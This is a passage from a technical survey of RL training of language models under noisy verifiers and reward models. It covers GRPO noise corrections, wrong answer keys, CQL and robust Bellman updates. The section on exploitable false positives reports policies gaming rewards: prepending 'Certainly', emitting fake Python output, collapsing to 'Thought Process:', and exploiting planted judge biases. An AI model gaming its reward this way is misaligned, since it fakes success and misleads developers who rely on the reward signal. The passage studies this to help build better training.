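Every token in the response gets this same advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. A wrong verdict therefore shifts every token's advantage by the same amount, as in PPO at $\lambda = 1$. If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

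The variant Dr.GRPO ("GRPO done right") subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Unlike GRPO, it also doesn't divide each response's loss by the response's length. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that the standard deviation is small for prompts on which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight.

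Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. The table gives the GRPO advantages with and without verifier errors.

| Verifier's behaviour | Right answer, accepted | Right answer, rejected | Wrong answer, accepted | Wrong answer, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| Rejects one right answer | 2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | 1.29 | – | 1.29 | −0.77 |
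| Rejects both right answers | – | 0 | – | 0 |

A single verifier error changes every advantage in the group. When the verifier rejects one of the two right answers, GRPO makes that answer less likely and gives the other an advantage about 50% larger than it should be.

### Random flips shrink the signal

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on a prompt. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ (the false-positive rate) and rejects a right answer with probability $b$ (the false-negative rate). If these errors are random, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them is $1-a-b$ instead of 1. With $r^*$ for the correct reward and $\tilde r$ for the observed one,

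$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

The observed success rate is $\mu = a + (1-a-b)\,p$. Subtracting it removes the constant $a$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] - \mu = (1-a-b)(r^* - p)$$

This is the clean Dr.GRPO advantage multiplied by $1-a-b$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which differs from that of the correct ones, so its signal shrinks by

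$$(1-a-b)\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

For a success rate of 0.25 with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the first factor is 0.7 and the observed success rate is 0.275. The standard deviation rises from 0.433 to 0.4465, so GRPO keeps $0.7 \times 0.433/0.4465$, or about 68% of the clean signal. The same flip rates remove much more of the signal on very hard and very easy prompts.

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Signal left in Dr.GRPO | Signal left in GRPO |
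|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.4% | 70% | 31% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 70% | 68% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% | 47% |
| 98% | 78.6% | 70% | 24% |

These figures assume groups large enough for the measured standard deviation to be accurate. With clean rewards, GRPO gives extra weight to the prompts at both ends of the table. Random errors in the rewards keep the standard deviation from getting small, which removes most of that extra weight.

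At a 2% success rate, about six out of seven accepted answers are wrong. The average update still favors right answers, because the verifier accepts only one wrong answer in ten. A wrong answer's average advantage is −0.04 and a right answer's is 2.16. However, it takes many samples for the updates to approach these averages.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study how these updates add up over training. They call the factor $1-a-b$ by its name from medical testing, Youden's index, or $J$. In their simplest model, the share $w$ of wrong answers to a prompt changes as

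$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Random noise thus affects the rate of learning and leaves its destination alone as long as $a+b$ is below 1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on Python problems with synthetic flips, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

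The slowdown can still be severe. In the same analysis, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as $1/t^2$ with clean rewards but only as $1/t$ if there are any false negatives. Cutting the share by a factor of 100 then takes about 100 times as long instead of 10. Real training runs stop well before that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the accuracy that Rad and colleagues measured at $J = 0.3$: 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean training. GRPO's normalisation would produce that order, because at a low success rate false positives inflate the standard deviation more than false negatives do, and so shrink the updates further.

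El Mansouri and colleagues also dispute that the destination stays the same. They include the KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their basic model, and prove that noise then lowers the success rate at which the policy settles. That rate solves

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\frac{1-a-b}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma(p)}\right)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. For a reference model at 25% and the flip rates above, a very strong penalty of $\beta = 1$ gives 57% with noise and 81% without. At $\beta = 0.1$, both are within a millionth of 100%. The theorem is correct, but with a weak penalty it predicts almost no loss, so large losses in an experiment must come mainly from something else, such as a limited training budget.

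### Correcting for known flip rates

If a developer knows the flip rates, the average error is easy to undo. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. This correction has no effect by itself in GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. The method therefore also estimates what the standard deviation would have been without noise, and divides by that instead.

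They tested the correction on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with random flips and Dr.GRPO. The table gives final accuracy. Clean training reached 74.33% for Qwen3 0.6B and 65.69% for Llama 3.2 1B.

| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3 0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3 0.6B, corrected | Llama 3.2 1B, uncorrected | Llama 3.2 1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15% | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
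| 10%, 20% | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 20%, 30% | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 30%, 40% | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 40%, 50% | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helped in every row. On the harder MATH benchmark, flip rates of 30% and 40% lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 52.24% to 24.87%, and the correction raised it only to 31.58%. Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.2 points at the same flip rates, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

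Oddly, the corrected Llama 3.2 1B beat clean training by about five points at low noise. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that, in Dr.GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, here $1/0.7$. A higher learning rate combined with a weaker KL penalty would have the same effect, and the clean run might have benefited from that change too. Gupta and Joshi add that the main experiments ran without PPO-style clipping, and that restoring it raised the accuracy of uncorrected noisy training by about six points.

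Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same reward correction, which they call backward correction. It divides by $1-a-b$, which magnifies random variation when noise is heavy. Their alternative, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate $b$. It replaces the advantages with weights of $b$ for accepted answers and $b-1$ for rejected ones, or 0.2 and −0.8 when $b = 0.2$. The average weight is then zero for right answers and negative for wrong ones, so probability moves from wrong answers to right ones.

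Those two weights are the observed reward minus 0.8. Forward correction therefore replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline of $1-b$, and a baseline does not change the expected gradient. The average update for a prompt has the same direction and the same 70% strength as in uncorrected Dr.GRPO. In practice, the correction changes the variance of the updates and the effect of groups where the verifier rejects every answer. Such a group now lowers the probability of all its answers instead of having no effect.

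Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six maths benchmarks. With random flips at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, they report that both corrections performed close to clean training. They also studied the natural errors of a rule-based checker, which rejects many right answers because of their format. To estimate $b$ during training, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. For example, if the checker rejects 400 answers and the small model overturns 15 of 40 sampled rejections, about 150 right answers were wrongly rejected. If the checker also accepted 600 answers, the estimate is 150 wrongly rejected out of 750 right answers, or $b = 0.2$.

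Forward correction with this estimate beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average, depending on the model. Using a language model's verdicts directly as rewards did worse than the plain checker for all four models, and it lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

Another of their tests made the verifier's errors depend on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats but 45% in risky ones, such as decimals. The same response always got the same verdict. Uncorrected GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while backward correction raised it to 31.2% and forward correction to 31.9%. The flip rates alone don't explain the drop, since $J$ was positive for both ordinary formats (0.75) and risky ones (0.35), so the policy should still have improved, though slowly. Both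 corrections also bypass GRPO's normalisation, which may account for much of the recovery.

### Errors that a whole group shares

Errors in a group often occur together because a bad unit test or answer key affects every response to the prompt. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result in a group. This changes a reward of $r$ to $1-r$, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If a group is reversed with probability $f$, the average advantage is $1-2f$ times the clean one in both GRPO and Dr.GRPO.

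The damage can take a different form if right and wrong answers get separate shared errors. Suppose that, for a whole group at a time, the verifier accepts all wrong answers with probability 0.1 and, independently, rejects all right answers with probability 0.2. The advantages are intact 72% of the time and reversed 2% of the time. In the remaining 26%, all rewards are equal, so there is no update. The average is again 70% of the clean signal, but most of the damage comes from lost updates and very little from updates in the wrong direction.

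Qwen3 8B reached a final reward of 0.883 when 10% noise reversed whole groups, almost the same as the 0.884 it reached with clean training. At the same noise rate, it reached 0.863 when the noise reversed the results of individual responses and 0.852 when it reversed individual test results. GRPO's normalisation probably explains part of the gap. With right-or-wrong rewards and a 90% success rate, 10% noise leaves 80% of the signal if it reverses whole groups but only 62% if it reverses answers independently.

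Whole-group noise lowered performance by less than one point at rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%, averaged over two late evaluations. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. Plesner and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a guarantee. They had only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues found similar tolerance with PPO. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

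### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time a prompt came up, so a reversed group in one pass through the data could be right in the next. An error in an answer key is repeated in every pass. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that this repeated error is the realistic kind and that GRPO does not tolerate it.

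The flip-rate formula shows why a wrong answer key can be worse than a random flip. For a prompt with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so $b = 1$. It accepts the wrong answers that match the key, so $J = 1-a-1 = -a$. If the policy never gives the answer in the key, all rewards are zero and the policy gets no update from them. If two of eight answers are right, four make the same mistake, and the key contains that mistake, the mistaken answers get an advantage of +1 and the right ones get −1. Each update on the prompt then reinforces the mistake.

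Earlier work by Shao and colleagues seemed to show that wrong labels hardly matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on supposedly all-wrong labels, taken from the model's own failed attempts, and came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those labels by hand and found that 8 were correct, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had rejected an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual review to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with labels that really were wrong.

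Compared with training on clean labels, training on these labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (the last two are mathematics competitions). It did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box. Averaged over the benchmarks, 10% wrong labels lowered the score by 1.5 points and 100% lowered it by 9.8, so the first 10% caused about 15% of the full drop.

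Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half of the labels wrong, including Dr.GRPO, forward correction and DAPO, which skips groups whose rewards are all equal. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points across all the benchmarks, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Forward correction failed even though the researchers gave it the true noise rates. The formula predicts this failure, because forward correction uses the same pair of rates for every prompt and so cannot reverse the sign on the prompts where $J$ is negative.

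Human mistakes were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction did not consistently improve scores.

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the dispute by separating the kinds of noise. The results in which training tolerates noise come from random flips, while those in which noise does serious damage come from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. In the format test by Cai and colleagues, the verdicts were permanent too, yet correction worked, and right answers in every format were still more likely to pass than wrong ones. The correction fails when $J$ is negative on particular prompts, whether or not the error is permanent.

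Gupta and Joshi also warn that some of the benchmarks may have been in Qwen2.5-Math 7B's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This casts doubt on results from MATH-500 in particular. Zhu and Kang's other tests include AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which came out after the model.

Labels from majority voting carry the same risk, since the policy's most common answer is treated as the correct one. One study in the review found that only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. The policy's wrong answers varied, so few matched a wrong majority label. This protection can weaken as the policy's answers become more uniform. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

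### False positives that the policy can trigger

A wrong answer key affects rewards only on its own prompt. If a verifier accepts wrong answers because of some general feature, such as a word, the policy can exploit that feature on every prompt.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly, and added specific faults to the verifier. The experiments mainly used DAPO, with similar results for Dr.GRPO. Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the verifier rejected right answers containing a common piece of mathematical formatting, because the policy learned to avoid it.

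Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. Almost all rewards were then equal, so GRPO had little to learn from and accuracy stopped improving. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of otherwise normal solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. With "python" as the trigger, the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

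The false-positive rate at the start gave little indication of the later failure. If 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger, $a$ is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, so the verifier looks excellent. But each of those answers gets the same positive advantage as a right one, so they become more common. As their share of the wrong answers approaches 100%, $a$ approaches 1 and $J$ falls to zero. The formula for random flips still describes each step, but it can't predict the whole run because $a$ changes as the policy does.

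Language models used as verifiers have faults of this kind even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another study, five of ten runs on a maths dataset collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on verdicts from two language models. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, rewards rose while true performance peaked at 0.704 and then declined. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, true performance peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training.

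Gupta and Joshi report that neither noise correction has been tested against such faults. Checking against a reliable verifier helps. In the arithmetic experiments, a check every 10 steps was enough to make learning slower to take off instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required a check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### From verifiers to preference rewards

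El Mansouri and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary preference training. They replaced the verifier with off-the-shelf reward models and converted the models' scores to 0 or 1. They estimated the flip rates on a fifth of the data, using correct answers and copies with mistakes inserted. One maths reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. Another, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had rates of 21.6% and 32.4%.

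With Dr.GRPO, the correction added 2.3 points for Qwen3 0.6B with either reward model. For Llama 3.2 1B, it added 4.5 points with the Llama-based reward model and 6.7 with AceMath. On a code benchmark, where a third reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

There are two reasons to doubt these gains. First, AceMath has the higher $J$, 0.59 against 0.46, but without correction it produced the worse policy in every comparison. The measured rates may not hold for the policy's own mistakes, which differ from the inserted ones. Second, in one GRPO run the researchers corrected the rewards but not the standard deviation. According to their own algebra, this partial correction should have no effect, but accuracy was 72.82% with it and 76.47% without it. If that 3.65-point difference is chance variation between runs, it is larger than the 2.65 points that the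 full correction gained in the same setting.

Most preference reward models give continuous scores, and converting them to 0 or 1 hides a problem with GRPO. Suppose the true scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and independent errors add a standard deviation of $s$. GRPO then keeps about $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$ of the signal. If eight replies are equally good, $\sigma$ is zero and the scores differ only by error, but GRPO still divides by their standard deviation, which stretches the errors into full-sized advantages. Right-or-wrong rewards often avoid this because equally good answers usually get equal rewards. Dr.GRPO avoids it too, since small differences in score stay small.

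Subtracting the group mean removes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt. Such errors made up most of the disagreement that Banerjee and colleagues found among reward models on reasoning prompts. But a bias towards long answers remains, because it consistently raises the scores of longer replies relative to the group mean. GRPO also collapsed in DVPO's dialogue tests.

Research suggests that policies quickly learn to exploit such biases when a language model grades open-ended answers against a list of criteria. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the policy learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 training steps. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers. Of the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

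## Conservative Q-learning and robust Bellman updates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and robust Bellman updates come from offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. PPO and GRPO, by contrast, keep collecting rewards for responses that the policy has just written. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, while robust Bellman updates prepare the policy for a change in its environment. Neither was designed to handle wrong labels, though Zhu and colleagues name both as examples of worst-case methods that are too cautious.

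### Learning values from a fixed dataset

A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. In text generation, the action is the next token, or a whole reply if the method treats a reply as one step. PPO's value model predicts only $V(s)$, the average Q-value over the actions the policy might choose.

Q-learning works from recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

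$$T(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This is a Bellman update, which computes each value from the values one step later. Taking the maximum can overestimate values when the data is fixed. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, but the dataset contains only two of them, and the estimates for the other eight are guesses with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the eight guesses is about 0.78 on average, so the target is far too high, and further updates carry the error back to earlier states. A policy that could act would try the overrated action, receive 0.5 and lower its estimate, but an offline policy can't make this correction because it collects no new data.

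Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(Q(s,a)-T(s,a))^2\big]$$

averaged over the states in the dataset. Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives the share of each action in the data, $\mu$ is the distribution of actions to penalise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this loss lowers the values of actions that are likely under $\mu$ and raises the values of recorded actions. In the main version of CQL, $\mu$ is proportional to $\exp(Q)$, so the penalty concentrates on whatever currently looks best.

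If every state and action has its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = T(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

An action loses value if it is more common under $\mu$ than in the data, and gains value if it is less common.

The lower-bound result concerns the policy's average value. When $\mu$ is the policy $\pi$ itself, each update changes that average by

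$$-\alpha\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)}-1\right) = -\alpha\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)}$$

This is zero if the policy copies the data and negative otherwise, so CQL never overestimates the policy's value, although it can overestimate the values of individual actions. Without the term that raises the Q-values of recorded actions, every Q-value would be a lower bound, but a much looser one.

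With a finite dataset, $\alpha$ must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The proof assumes that the average recorded reward approaches the true reward as records accumulate. Labels from a biased annotator break this assumption because their average approaches the wrong number. CQL then gives a lower bound on a value that is already too high.

In simulated control tasks, CQL did best on data that mixed good and bad behaviour. On records of Hopper, a one-legged robot, that combined a random policy with an expert one, it scored 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best alternative. On expert records alone, it scored 109.9, and the best alternative scored 110.3. Kumar and colleagues also trained on 1% of the records of an agent playing Atari games. CQL scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, while the better of two earlier methods scored 384. With 10% of the records, CQL came second in two of the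 five games. None of these tests used noisy rewards.

### When the better reply is rare

Suppose a dataset contains two replies to a prompt, and a reply's value is the chance that a judge approves of it. The common reply makes up 80% of the records and has a value of 0.60. The rare one makes up 20% and has a value of 0.70. Each reply ends the exchange, so its target is its average recorded reward. The table shows CQL's estimates with $\mu$ uniform and $\alpha = 0.1$.

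| | Common reply | Rare reply |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Share in the data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share under μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio of μ to the data | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Change made by the penalty | +0.0375 | −0.15 |
| CQL estimate | 0.6375 | 0.55 |

A policy that picks the highest estimate now picks the worse reply, even though every label is right. The order of the estimates reverses when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.053. Using $\mu \propto \exp(Q)$ instead of a uniform distribution gives estimates of 0.635 and 0.559, which hardly changes the result.

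The lower bound still holds for a policy that chooses each reply half the time, since CQL estimates its value at 0.594 and the true value is 0.65. But the bound only covers the policy's average value, so CQL can still rank the replies incorrectly.

The outcome is less drastic if $\mu$ follows the policy throughout training. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy then maximises its expected reward in the data minus $\alpha$ times the sum of squares above. That sum measures distance from the data, so it plays the role that the KL penalty plays in RLHF. For a single-step choice, as long as no share falls below zero, the solution is

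$$\pi(a) = \pi_{\text{data}}(a)\left(1 + \frac{T(a)-\bar T}{2\alpha}\right)$$

where $\bar T$ is the average reward in the data, here 0.62. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rare reply's share rises from 20% to 28%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it reaches 100%. In this form, too much caution slows the improvement down instead of reversing it.

Random label noise makes a fixed $\alpha$ more likely to reverse the order of the two values. If 20% of the judge's verdicts flip, the recorded values move to 0.56 and 0.62, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The penalty stays the same, so the order now reverses once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.032.

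Distrusting rare replies makes sense when data is scarce. With 100 records, the standard error of the average is about 0.05 for the common reply and about 0.10 for the rare one, so a high average for the rare reply is more likely to be luck. With 100,000 records, both standard errors are below 0.004, yet at $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty still lowers the rare reply's estimated value by 0.15. The theory allows a smaller $\alpha$ as the dataset grows, but a developer has to reduce it.

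CQL does not correct wrong labels on a common reply. Suppose the common reply deserves only 0.40, but the annotators recorded 0.60 because they like long answers. CQL's estimate is still 0.6375, which is further from the truth than the raw average. The size of the adjustment depends on how often a reply appears, not on whether its labels are accurate. If the annotators had instead overrated the rare reply, which really deserved 0.50, the same adjustment would have led to the right choice.

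Preference data complicates CQL because each pair contains a rejected response as well as a chosen one. CQL's penalty raises the values of both, and only the squared error separates them.

### Planning for a changed environment

The robust Bellman operator deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Engineers often train a robot in a simulator whose friction or mass differs from the real machine's, so the same action can lead to different results after deployment. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, therefore define an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions and use the worst of them:

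$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The set contains every distribution that differs from the training environment's by moving at most a share $\rho$ of the probability.

Suppose an action leads to states worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.67. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst state in the environment. Panaganti and colleagues assume a "fail state" worth zero, such as a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. The robust value is then $0.67 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0.58$.

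Replacing the best 10% of outcomes with zero gives the same number. With a fail state, the robust value always equals $1-\rho$ times the CVaR of the worst $1-\rho$ of outcomes. At small $\rho$, the operator therefore stays close to the mean and, in this example, far from the minimum of 0.2.

Finding the worst case directly would require data from environments that nobody has recorded. Panaganti and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the minimum as

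$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max(\eta - V(s'),\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

where the expectation uses only the training environment and $V(s')$ is the highest Q-value in the next state. In the example, the best cutoff is $\eta = 0.9$, which gives $0.81 - 0.23 = 0.58$ again. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), trains one function to predict the cutoff for every state and action. It then fits the Q-values to the resulting targets and repeats both steps.

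Apart from approximation errors, the learned policy provably approaches the best robust policy, with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ records. The proof requires the data to cover every situation that any policy could reach in the training environment. CQL was developed because real datasets lack that coverage, and no text dataset comes close to it.

The researchers trained policies under standard conditions on Hopper and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. They then tested the policies after changing the force on the cart, disturbing the actions or altering the stiffness of the Hopper robot's leg joint. Averaged over 20 runs, RFQI lost less performance than its non-robust counterpart. On CartPole it did about as well as an older robust method that needs data from several versions of the environment. RFQI's theory assumes the reward is known exactly, and the tests changed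 the dynamics but added no errors to the rewards.

This protection is of little use in ordinary text generation, where the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token. Applied literally, the operator would multiply each next state's value by $1-\rho$, because the worst case moves a share $\rho$ of the probability to the fail state. With $\rho = 0.01$, a reward of 1 at the end of a response would be worth 0.37 at its start if the response had 100 tokens, and 0.05 if it had 300. The policy would learn to prefer short responses, whether or not their labels were right. The operator makes more sense in a conversation with several turns, where the user's next message is uncertain.

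Panaganti and colleagues note that an uncertainty set for rewards would work similarly. This would be closer to the problem of noisy preferences, but the set can change which response is chosen only if it is wider for some responses than for others. Setting those widths requires some idea of which labels are doubtful.

### The minimum over several value heads

For comparison with DVPO, Zhu and colleagues built a simpler stand-in for the robust Bellman update, which they describe as a PPO method based on the robust Bellman operator. Its value model has several output layers, or heads, each predicting a value for every token. The method uses the lowest prediction both as its value estimate and to set the target for training the value model.

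This minimum is taken over a few learned predictions, whereas RFQI's is over possible environments. The minimum over predictions is closer to clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two Q-values to counter overestimation.

If the heads' errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the minimum is too low by a predictable amount.

| Number of heads | Average error of the minimum, in standard deviations |
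|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 5 | −1.16 |
| 10 | −1.54 |

The value for three heads is exactly $-3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$. Adding heads makes an average more accurate, but it makes a minimum more pessimistic.

A uniform bias does little harm in PPO. Suppose three heads disagree with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every token, so their minimum is 0.085 below their mean. If $\lambda = 0.95$ and there is no discounting, each step back from the end of the response lowers the target by another 0.004, because the target relies partly on the next token's pessimistic estimate. At 100 tokens from the end, the target is about 0.42 too low. But the advantage, which is this target minus the minimum, is 0.085 too high at every token. Adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the expected update.

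Taking the minimum causes problems when the heads disagree more about some continuations than about others. Suppose an unusual but good token raises the true value by 0.05, and the standard deviation among three heads rises from 0.05 to 0.15 because they were trained on little such text. The wider spread lowers the minimum by 0.085, so the token's temporal-difference error is −0.035 instead of 0.05. At $\lambda = 0$, PPO would make this good token less likely. This over-conservatism resembles what CQL does to the rare reply.

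Taking the minimum can also fail to produce cautious estimates. Kumar and colleagues compared the values that several methods predicted for their own policies with the rewards those policies earned. The table shows the overestimate on three Hopper datasets, with negative numbers for underestimates.

| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
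| CQL without raising recorded actions | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| Minimum of 2 Q-functions | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Minimum of 10 Q-functions | 320,000 | 8,920 | 1.1 trillion |
| Minimum of 20 Q-functions | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

Even the lowest of 20 estimates was far too high. The maximum in the Q-learning target selects actions whose values all the Q-functions overestimate, and each update builds on the previous overestimate. PPO's value model doesn't take a maximum over untried actions, so its estimates are unlikely to diverge like this. But its heads all learn from the same rewards, so taking their minimum cannot remove a bias in the reward model, just as taking the minimum over several reward models could not.

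Zhu and colleagues report that training on the minimum collapses the predicted values towards their lower bound and suppresses the high values that a policy could learn from. Their benchmark results fit a milder version of this criticism, since the method did better than plain PPO when they trained on maths but worse when they trained on science questions. They didn't test CQL or RFQI, so their results provide little evidence about either. Kumar and colleagues expected CQL to be less conservative than robust methods, reasoning that it doesn't underestimate every action.

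### Conservative values for text

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapted these ideas to language models. Its method, ILQL, gives a language model two $Q$ heads and a $V$ head, and combines optimism about recorded tokens with pessimism about all others.

ILQL's optimism comes from how it trains $V$. Let $u$ be a recorded token's Q-value, taken from the lower of the two heads, minus $V$. ILQL minimises $|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, which with $\tau$ close to 1 penalises $V$ much more for being too low than for being too high. $V$ therefore settles near the highest Q-value among the tokens that appear in the data. This approximates the maximum in the Bellman target without evaluating tokens that are absent from the data.

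The pessimism is CQL's penalty, which has a familiar form for text. With $\mu \propto \exp(Q)$, the penalty equals

$$-\log\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

for each recorded token $a$. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning, with Q-values in place of the model's usual outputs. CQL on text therefore mixes value learning with imitation of the dataset, which explains why a frequent mistake survives it.

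To generate text, ILQL takes a model fine-tuned on the dataset and adds a multiple of $Q - V$ to the log-probability of each token. Without the penalty, rare tokens could have very inaccurate Q-values and still get chosen. Snell and colleagues found that almost any small weight on the penalty worked with this method, but the weight needed careful tuning when they generated text from the Q-values alone.

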